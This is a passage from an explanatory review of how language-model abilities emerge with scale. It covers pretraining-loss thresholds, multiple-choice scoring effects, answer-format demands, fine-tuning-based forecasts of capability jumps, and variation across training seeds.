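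Daniels and colleagues trained models of four sizes. The larger models improved after fewer examples, but all four began to improve on the first prediction when their pretraining loss reached about 0.065. On the second, the change began at a loss slightly above 0.1. These losses are squared errors, so they are not comparable with 2.2. In one version of the recall test, the smallest model improved at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

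The two predictions are parts of one task but have different thresholds. By removing connections from a trained model, the team found that the first prediction depended on just 200 connections and the second on 40 others. The first set uses the label, while the second mostly uses the numbers after it. This helps explain why the two abilities arrive separately, which the loss alone cannot do. But the researchers analyzed a late checkpoint, so they didn't show that either set formed when the model reached the corresponding threshold.

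They found a similar split in OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In a Spanish-to-English translation test with meaningless labels in place of the language names, success on the first token of the answer jumped at about 50,000 training steps. Success on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. When the prompts used the words "Spanish" and "English", the gap between the two tokens disappeared. So the model could begin a translation before it could work out from two examples that it was supposed to translate.

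### When the training text changes

A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only within the training setup of Du and colleagues, who say that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable. The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. If another tokenizer splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises from 2.2 to 2.75. The mix of text also matters, since replacing a tenth of the corpus with code that has a loss of 1.0 would lower the average from 2.2 to 2.08 without changing the model's exam skills.

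Measuring every model's loss per character on the same text removes the most obvious of these problems, but not all of them. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, compared open models this way and found that some with the same average loss had different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They argue that the average gives every token equal weight, although the loss on some tokens is much more informative about a given ability. They therefore learned a separate weight for each token in a set of 550 examples. The weighted loss predicted benchmark scores with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

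Different training text is a likely reason for such gaps. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers in benchmarks. The relationship followed a shifted power law:

answer loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, while changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved it. A different tokenizer or architecture usually had only a small effect.

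Two of their models show how much the training text can affect loss on exam answers. Both were Llama models with 417 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens, and both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text. On the correct answers in MMLU, the model trained on web pages selected for educational value had a loss of 2.24, while the model trained on a broader web collection had a loss of 5.33.

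These power laws show no threshold. For one family of models, the loss on the correct answers to a set of hard science questions followed the curve closely, although accuracy never rose above chance. This is consistent with the flat probabilities on MMLU and C-Eval, because a model can make the correct answer and the wrong ones more likely at the same time. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, loss-to-loss laws have been extrapolated to about twenty times the training compute. But even a precise forecast of answer loss may not show when accuracy will start to rise.

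### Equal loss on the same text

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that models trained on the same text to equal loss have equal ability. They propose that researchers compare model designs by loss alone, after checking that the relationship between loss and ability holds. For their own check, they trained models of two transformer designs, ranging from 4 million to 134 million parameters. The designs differed in where the network rescales its internal signals. On several simple benchmarks, including one of easy science questions, scores followed the same trend against loss for both designs. The check needed tasks on which tiny models already beat chance, so it could not include an exam like MMLU, on which much larger models still score at chance.

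Math problems provide the clearest counterexample. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that contain many alternative components, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. All the models were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss on training text and unseen text, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. On the math problems in GSM8K, adding experts helped only up to a point, after which the loss on the correct answers rose again even as the pretraining loss kept falling, and accuracy sometimes fell.

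At equal pretraining loss, the models that used more computation per token did better on math. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights could produce a similar gap between factual recall and reasoning, so the gap isn't limited to unusual architectures. Later reinforcement learning and extra computing power at test time did not remove it. The loss on the correct answers got worse along with the accuracy, so exact-match scoring cannot be the cause.

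*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report from the company and university where Du and colleagues did their work, describes a similar result in a much larger model. The model has 2.5 times the usual number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. The extra heads didn't improve the training loss, but they consistently raised scores on BBH and on MMLU, one of the four exams with a threshold at 2.2.

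Models with similar pretraining losses can also perform differently after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. It reports such differences on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, among some models in three of five groups. In three groups, a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse.

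Liu, Xie and colleagues raised an older objection in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the loss had levelled off near this value, further training still improved results on other tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. They linked the better results to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

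Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from their minimum loss, and that they tested the models with prompts, not fine-tuning. The reply is convincing for these experiments, because all the models near the minimum give almost the same probabilities for the same text and so should respond alike to prompts taken from such text. The models differ in their internal features, which matter when someone trains them further.

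But the reply doesn't cover the results on GSM8K, where the models were not near their minimum and answered prompts without fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also say they did not test some designs, including mixture-of-experts networks. The evidence for equal ability at equal loss is therefore strongest for standard transformers trained on the same text, and for tasks that need recall or common sense. It is weaker for math problems, so a threshold measured on GSM8K for one model may not hold for another, even if both were trained on the same text.

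## Multiple-choice exams, wrong options and answer format

A model's multiple-choice score depends on whether it has learned the answers, but also on how much probability it assigns to the wrong options and, in the usual format, on whether it can answer with a letter. The flat stretch in the MMLU scores that Du and colleagues plotted against pretraining loss therefore doesn't prove that their models had learned none of the answers.

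### From log-probability to grade

The score on one question takes four steps to compute:

1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, measured against everything in its vocabulary.
2. The exponential of this number is the option's probability.
3. The scoring program ignores all continuations except the listed options and divides the correct option's probability by their total. The result is the correct option's share.
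4. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if this is the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 | −2.53 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
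| Share of the correct option | 29% | 36% | 47% |
| Brier score | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles from each model to the next, but the grade changes only once. If the large model had given the most probable wrong option 0.09 instead of 0.07, its grade would also be 0. With four options, the grade is always 1 if the correct option has more than 50% of their total probability, and always 0 if it has less than 25%. All three models fall between these limits, so their grades depend on how the rest is split among the wrong options.

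### Wrong options and predictability

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how each step weakens the link between scores and training compute. They tested five families of open models, including Pythia and OLMo, on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute across the models in each family.

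On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but grading answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations again. Across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarizing the correlations, the metrics followed this order from strongest to weakest correlation at least 82% of the time.

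Much of the predictability is therefore lost in the third step, before any threshold applies. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this loss to the wrong options. As compute grows, the wrong options tend to gain probability along with the correct one, perhaps because better models learn what kind of answer fits the question. But among questions where the correct option has the same probability, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

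Three of the same researchers wrote the 2023 critique, in which using the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. In this study, using that metric did not make scores easier to predict. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump and still leave a curve that is hard to forecast.

The correlations show how well compute predicts scores, but not whether scores jump, because a score that fluctuates without jumping also correlates weakly with compute. Part of the final drop would occur even if grades followed compute perfectly. If a question switches once from wrong to right as compute increases, and a fraction q of the models get it right, the rank correlation is about √(3q(1 − q)), which exceeds 0.75 only if q is between a quarter and three quarters. If only the top tenth of models by compute can answer the question, the correlation is 0.52.

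### From one question to a whole exam

If each question switches once from wrong to right, the exam score at a given level of compute is the fraction of questions that have already switched, so the width of the rise depends on how far apart the switches are. If they are spread evenly over four powers of ten in compute, the score takes 3.2 powers of ten to climb from 10% to 90%, even though every question jumps. If they follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, the score can make that climb within one doubling of compute only if about two thirds of the questions switch within a 1.7-fold range, and the threshold in the scoring rule does not explain why they would cluster so closely.

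Averaging makes the rise gradual, but the wrong options still affect the score. For example, suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.08 on each of two questions. If the most probable wrong option has 0.07 on both, the model gets both right. If it has 0.01 on one and 0.13 on the other, the average is still 0.07, but the model gets only one right. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, though they leave open whether this can be done accurately.

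Models can also get worse at some questions for a while as they grow. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by the squared gap between the correct option's share of the probability and 1. As compute grew, results on the easy questions improved, then got worse, then improved again. Results on the hard questions got worse, then improved. Before the jump, these opposing trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall score flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where results on the easy questions started improving again. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

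The researchers suggest that distractors mislead small models on the hard questions. One question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation, and 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy".

Letter preferences could produce a similar pattern. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that small models strongly favour the letter A. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the results of models below the jump, so questions whose correct answer is A would tend to look easy. If the preference for A grows with scale and then fades, results on these questions will rise and then fall, while results on the others will fall and then rise, even if the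 models' knowledge never changes.

Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. The averaged curve predicted the rise better than a sigmoid fitted to accuracy. However, they chose the cutoff by looking at where accuracy had jumped, so the test doesn't show that the method could have found the jump in advance.

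Under the continuous score, performance improved smoothly on a test of questions in Persian but still rose sharply on MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems. In the sharp cases, something must make performance on many questions improve at about the same time.

### Task demands

One candidate is a difficulty that every question shares because of how the test is set up. Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands, and they can make a child fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

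They tested each of four abilities with a less demanding test and a more demanding one. For grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs". The more demanding test showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one. For reasoning problems, the less demanding test compared the probabilities of set answers, while the more demanding test required the model to write its own answer.

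Models generally scored better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick problems with a tempting wrong answer. However, Pythia's gap on the two reasoning tasks hardly changed with size, and the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance on the numbered grammar questions at every size tested.

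Hu and Frank also followed OLMo 7B through ten checkpoints. For both abilities they tested, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier in training. In word prediction, the log-probability of the right word soon levelled off at a high value when measured directly, but improved more steadily when the prompt asked for the most likely next word. A task demand can therefore delay when an ability shows up in the scores without causing a jump. It causes a jump only if the model learns to meet the demand quickly, or if the scoring rule makes that learning look quick.

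### The same questions with and without letters

In multiple-choice exams, the main task demand is often giving the answer as a letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes two ways to present the same question. In the lettered format, the prompt contains a question, such as what Earth's core is mostly made of, and lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D. The correct response is B. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the list. The scoring program places each answer after the question in turn and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them, usually with a correction for length, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

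The cloze format is closer to ordinary next-token prediction, and Gu and colleagues recommend keeping it available for smaller models that have had only pretraining. But it can't properly handle options such as "none of the above", and it prevents a strong model from comparing the options.

The answer format can determine whether a model appears to have any of the knowledge that MMLU tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. These averaged 25.9% in the lettered format, which is about chance, and 37.5% in the cloze format. In a run with 13 billion parameters, the lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook the cloze score. The probability of the correct answer jumped too. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.7% in the lettered format and 60.6% in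 the cloze format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar contrast across 56 open models. MMLU scores with lettered answers stayed near chance and then rose sharply with compute, even when measured with the Brier score. Scores in the cloze format improved more smoothly. They then rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which are usually scored in the cloze format, as lettered questions. Scores on these tests then also rose sharply, even under the Brier score. This is strong evidence that the format matters, because the models and the underlying questions were the same.

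Practice with the multiple-choice format also lowered the amount of compute at which scores began to rise. The team fine-tuned models from before November 2023 on questions from multiple-choice tests other than MMLU. MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations before this practice and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less compute, after 64,000 practice questions. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The models may also have learned some facts from the practice, but the questions came from other tests and involved very little training compared with pretraining.

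### Learning to tie an answer to its letter

To answer in the lettered format, a model has to work out which option is correct and then produce its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated this step in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with questions that give away the answer. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested got all the questions right when it could write the colour instead of a letter.

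When answering with letters, OLMo 7B rose from near-chance accuracy to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. It still did poorly on harder exams at that stage, so it had learned the format before much of the material.

Work on fully trained models supports the idea of a shared skill. Wiegreffe and colleagues copied internal signals from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed. In a fine-tuned version of OLMo 7B, the same layer had the largest effect on the chosen letter in both the colour task and HellaSwag, and most of the effect came from a single attention head. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also separates symbol binding from the earlier stages of evaluating the options and selecting one. Neither result shows when these mechanisms formed.

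Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts in six formats during the training of OLMo 3 7B. They counted a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it. The model reached this point at step 70,000 for sentence completion, 85,000 for open questions and 99,000 for multiple choice. It took until step 868,000 to reach it for questions that asked for the incorrect option.

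If format were the only obstacle, every fact the model already knew in another format would become available as soon as it learned to answer multiple-choice questions. This held for 72.3% of the facts that could be tested, while the rest became available later or not at all. The model also used partly separate sets of attention heads and neurons for the same fact in different formats. Learning to answer with letters therefore doesn't make all of a model's knowledge available at once, but enough facts may become available together to make an exam score jump.

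The scoring rule can make that jump much steeper. As an illustration, suppose a model knows every answer but has a habit of choosing A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. Let s be the strength of its symbol binding, so that

probability of the correct letter = (1 − s) × habit + s

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the results are:

| Strength of symbol binding, s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
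|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter when it is B, C or D | 20% | 28% | 36% | 100% |
| Probability of A on those questions | 40% | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| Average probability of the correct letter, all questions | 25% | 32.5% | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Every question with the answer B, C or D switches from wrong to right at the same strength, s = 1/6, because the same bias causes all of these errors. Accuracy jumps from 25% to 100%, while the average probability of the correct letter rises by only a few percentage points.

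Something similar probably happened in the colour task. OLMo 7B was already choosing the right letters while its scores for the different letters were still close together, and the gap widened substantially only with much more training. The jump in accuracy therefore exaggerates how suddenly the model learned to use letters.

The grading threshold can't fully explain the jump on MMLU, because the average probability of the correct answer also jumped in the 13-billion-parameter run. In that run, the model probably learned the format quickly, and right-or-wrong grading made the resulting rise steeper. The same combination may have contributed to the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval, but not to the one they found on math problems, which have no lettered options.

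## Fine-tuning early checkpoints to predict a jump

The 2023 definition of emergence included unpredictability as well as sharpness. A developer who knows why MMLU scores rise steeply can't predict from that alone which future model will be the first to beat chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast that point from checkpoints that still scored at or near chance, as Wei had challenged the critics to do. They fine-tuned the checkpoints (trained them further on examples of the task) and measured how much earlier the scores began to improve.

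### Earlier improvement after fine-tuning

The experiments used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models from 2023, in versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K (math problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When prompted with a few solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints stayed near chance on all four tests. The two larger models began to improve before the end of their training.

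Snell and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues had done. Fine-tuned checkpoints began to improve at a higher loss than prompted ones, so weaker models could beat chance. The shift was about the same for all three model sizes and grew with the number of fine-tuning examples. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full training set produced such a large shift that even the earliest checkpoint beat chance.

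The shift seems to require a change to the model's parameters. On MMLU, the starting point was the same whether prompts included five solved examples or none. Prefix tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, did not move it either, although it raised the scores of models that had already begun to improve. But LoRA, which limits how the parameters can change, moved the starting point about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at its tightest setting.

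### The emergence law

To locate the starting point, Snell and colleagues fitted each curve with a hinge, a flat line that bends into a sloping one:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score on the flat part and A is the slope after the bend. E is the elbow, the loss at which improvement begins. A second formula, which they call an emergence law, describes how the elbow moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

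E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C are fitted separately for each test. As an illustration, if k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms, the elbow is at a loss of 2.16 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 1.99 after 500 and 1.81 after 5.

The last step treats a prompt with five solved examples like fine-tuning on five examples, so E(5) is the forecast for prompted models. This is a long extrapolation, since the smallest fine-tuning set for MMLU had almost 900 questions. The set could not be much smaller because the elbow would then move beyond the best available checkpoint. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the formula, and an ordinary power law in D generally gave worse predictions.

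Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter model, then compared its forecasts with the elbows of the prompted models, measured with all three sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1 nats. They also removed the later checkpoints to find out how far ahead the method could predict. The last column compares the training compute of the best checkpoint in the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model past the elbow.

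| Test | Forecast elbow | Observed elbow | Error | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

These are good forecasts for models that had barely begun to show the ability, but 0.1 nats is a loose standard. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, that is the difference in loss between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 34-billion-parameter model, which took 2.6 times as much compute to train. A forecast could miss by that much and still count as a success, even though it looks only two to four times ahead in compute.

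The method is also fragile. When Snell and colleagues left out some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning runs, more than a third of the forecasts missed by over 0.1 nats, mostly on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. They had drawn two random sets of examples at each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only the first sets gave an error of 1.56 nats, while using only the second sets gave 0.035. The stated uncertainty was too small for MMLU and CoLA, where the observed elbows fell outside the 90% interval. The lead on GSM8K comes from a fit that left out the last four checkpoints, even though the fit that left out only the last three had narrowly failed.

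The elbow also depends on the pretraining text. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture from the first, and its MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 2.32 rather than 2.23, with both losses measured on the same web text. The method correctly predicted that the second version would start improving at a higher loss, but it put the gap at 0.06 nats instead of 0.09. Such predictions could help developers choose between training mixtures before they pay to train a large model.

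Snell and colleagues also predicted when scores would start to rise on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the rise would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. Nobody has been able to check the forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same private data.

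### What the shift says about the cause

The elbow moved after fine-tuning even though the scoring rule stayed the same, so the rule alone cannot determine where a jump falls. The metric may still contribute, because fine-tuning also raises the probability of each correct token.

Gradual learning could produce the same shift. For example, suppose an answer has five tokens, and the loss on each is twice the gap between the pretraining loss and 1.5. Suppose also that fine-tuning halves the loss on each token.

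| Pretraining loss | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: probability of each correct token | 25% | 37% | 55% | 82% |
| Prompted: exact match | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned: probability of each correct token | 50% | 61% | 74% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned: exact match | 3% | 8% | 22% | 61% |

Exact match reaches 5% at a loss of 1.8 with prompting and at 2.1 after fine-tuning. This shift would be larger if more data lowered the answer loss further. Only the score changes abruptly in this example.

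Abrupt learning would produce the same pattern. In the two-parameter model of Nam and colleagues, a skill grows at a rate proportional to how often it comes up, and fine-tuning makes one skill come up all the time. Fine-tuning takes 2.9 units of time to bring a skill from 5% of full strength to half strength, 4.6 units from 1%, and 6.9 units from 0.1%. A short period of fine-tuning would therefore reveal the skill only in later checkpoints, and a longer one would reveal it in earlier checkpoints too.

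The hinge fit does not show that the jump is abrupt either, because a hinge has a corner built in and will produce an elbow even when fitted to a smooth curve that starts slowly. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up an abrupt change inside the model or brings out an ability that it already has.

Snell and colleagues give better evidence about the metric in a separate test, where they scored the prompted models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA by log-probability, which is continuous, instead of accuracy. The scores still stayed flat and then rose, as Du and colleagues found on MMLU with a different family of models. Right-or-wrong grading is therefore not enough to explain the jump on either benchmark. Snell and colleagues report no such check for GSM8K, so the metric explanation remains open there.

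Part of the shift on MMLU probably comes from learning the answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that training models on other multiple-choice tests made MMLU scores start to rise at much smaller amounts of compute. Training on about 600,000 worked math problems did the same for GSM8K, so the effect is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, before this fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 scored on average 19 percentage points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. After all the models were fine-tuned on the same problems, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the newer models' pretraining data contained more material resembling the test. A forecast based on one training mixture can therefore predict the jump too late if developers add such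 material to the next one.

### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues also reveal progress below the elbow by sampling repeatedly from the model, without changing it. They estimate the success rate as successes divided by attempts, and usually stop after one or two successes to save computing time.

An estimate from a single success is very rough. If a model's true rate is one in 10,000, the estimate from its first success will be off by at least a factor of two about half the time. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise. On a BIG-Bench task that involves working out dates, a forecast based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters was 0.352% for a model with 2.4 billion, which then scored 0.346%.

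The method measures success directly, so it works even when a problem has several correct solutions, where multiplying the token probabilities of one answer would fail. However, it requires that guessing almost never succeeds. If a model can solve one problem in a thousand and never guesses correctly, about a thousand attempts will usually reveal one or two successes. On a four-option exam, detecting a rise in accuracy from 25% to 25.1% with reasonable confidence would take about 750,000 questions. Fine-tuning can help here because it makes the rise appear in models that developers already have.

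Repeated sampling can also reveal a trend that does not last. Hu and colleagues warn that early progress may be a poor guide on tasks where the success rate rises faster as models grow. They studied five such tasks, but fitted the curves after seeing the results instead of predicting them.

Researchers can forecast an ability much further ahead once it has begun to improve. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in compute with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with about a thousand times less compute. Those forecasts covered abilities that had already begun to improve. According to Berti and colleagues, OpenAI did not publish the method and acknowledged in its report that some abilities remained unpredictable.

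### Gradual scores that resist forecasting

Forecasts also fail for scores that don't jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss. Researchers often assume that a score follows a straight line once they transform the loss, for instance by taking its exponential. This assumption worked well for only 18 of the tasks (39%).

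The other 28 tasks failed in several ways. Some scores got worse as the loss fell, some changed direction, some were very noisy and some had no clear trend. Only one category of failure, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, resembles a jump. In that category, an S-shaped curve fits better than a line but is hard to extrapolate.

The flat start of an S-shaped curve contains too little information. Suppose a score follows a logistic curve with height a, steepness k and midpoint m, where x is the logarithm of compute:

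score = a / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))) ≈ a × e^(−km) × e^(kx) when x is far below m

A forecaster can estimate k and the product a × e^(−km) from early measurements, but not the ceiling a and the midpoint m separately. A score that will level off at 10% therefore looks the same at first as one that will reach 100% but has its midpoint ln(10)/k further along. Even if growth were perfectly smooth, the forecaster could not predict how high the score will go, and real measurements are also noisy.

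The same task can also behave differently in two studies. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no trend in the second set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% figure is therefore specific to one set of models and tasks, and to one family of formulas.

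Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network called NeuNeu on the accuracy curves of 144 training runs, with 66 tasks per run. It predicts the scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though the logistic curves were given the language model's true future loss.

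About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that uses past scores. The token probabilities provided the rest, while average probabilities added nothing. This fits the evidence that an average over all tokens hides changes in particular skills. NeuNeu also performed well on 13 tasks that were not in its training data, and on a model that is not a pure transformer. NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

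A low average error does not show that NeuNeu can predict jumps. Suppose a score stays at 25% for the first 90% of a run and then jumps to 60%. A forecast of 25% throughout misses the jump entirely, yet its average error over the last 80% of the run is only 4.4 points. Hu, Pan and colleagues did not score jumps separately, and they tested only classification tasks. The errors also varied widely by task, from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ.

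*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gets its early signal from written solutions instead of past scores. The researchers give the model an expert's solution and record measures such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. These measures may improve even while the model cannot solve the problem itself. On ten multiple-choice tests, the average error of the paper's 18-fold extrapolation was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. All of these forecasts were for one model, OLMo 3 7B. On harder reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the measures during pretraining but did not forecast accuracy.

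### Sharp jumps on a predictable schedule

Some jumps are abrupt and yet easy to predict. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier in a text, the head looks back to "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before these heads form depends on two settings that developers choose in advance:

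steps = 573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text passages in each training step, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps when B is 16 and about 780 when B is 512. Predicted and observed timing correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

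A jump's sharpness is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone can predict it, and its predictability is equally weak evidence of its cause. Learning can produce a jump on a predictable schedule, as it also does in the sparse parity model, while exact-match scoring can produce one that is hard to forecast, as in Barak's long tasks.

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but real runs differ. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in random seed. Their ability to continue repeated sequences jumped at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler attention head, which looks at the previous token, always formed first, and its timing predicted the order of the jumps almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of training. A rule based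 on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected jumps that were already under way.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs with a different model width or a different artificial language. The jump fell within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them. Howe also designed ten runs in which the ability could not develop, using a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The simpler head still formed in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Combining the head's formation with an early improvement in the model's predictions removed the false alarms.

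## The same training run repeated with different seeds

Howe compared 30 small transformers, which all learned to continue repeated sequences, though at different times. On other tasks, some runs learn a skill and others never do, even though only the seed differs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that such splits between runs produce many of the jumps on graphs of score against model size. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

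Researchers found that near the model size where an ability jumps, training runs that differ only in their seed tend to fall into a failing group and a successful group, with few in between. The share of runs that succeed usually rises gradually as models grow. But most graphs show only one run per size, so the curve jumps wherever a failing run happens to be followed by a successful one at the next size.

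### One run at each size

As an illustration, suppose that a failing run scores 0% and a succeeding run scores 100%, and that the success rate rises over four model sizes:

| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Mean score | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The mean score rises by 20 to 30 points with each increase in size. Between the second and third sizes, the success rate rises by only 20 points, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 100% because successes now slightly outnumber failures.

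A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a single jump from failure to success about 68% of the time, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance. Another 28% of the time, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. In the remaining 4%, all four models fail or all four succeed. Averaging a few runs helps only a little, since the mean of three runs can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

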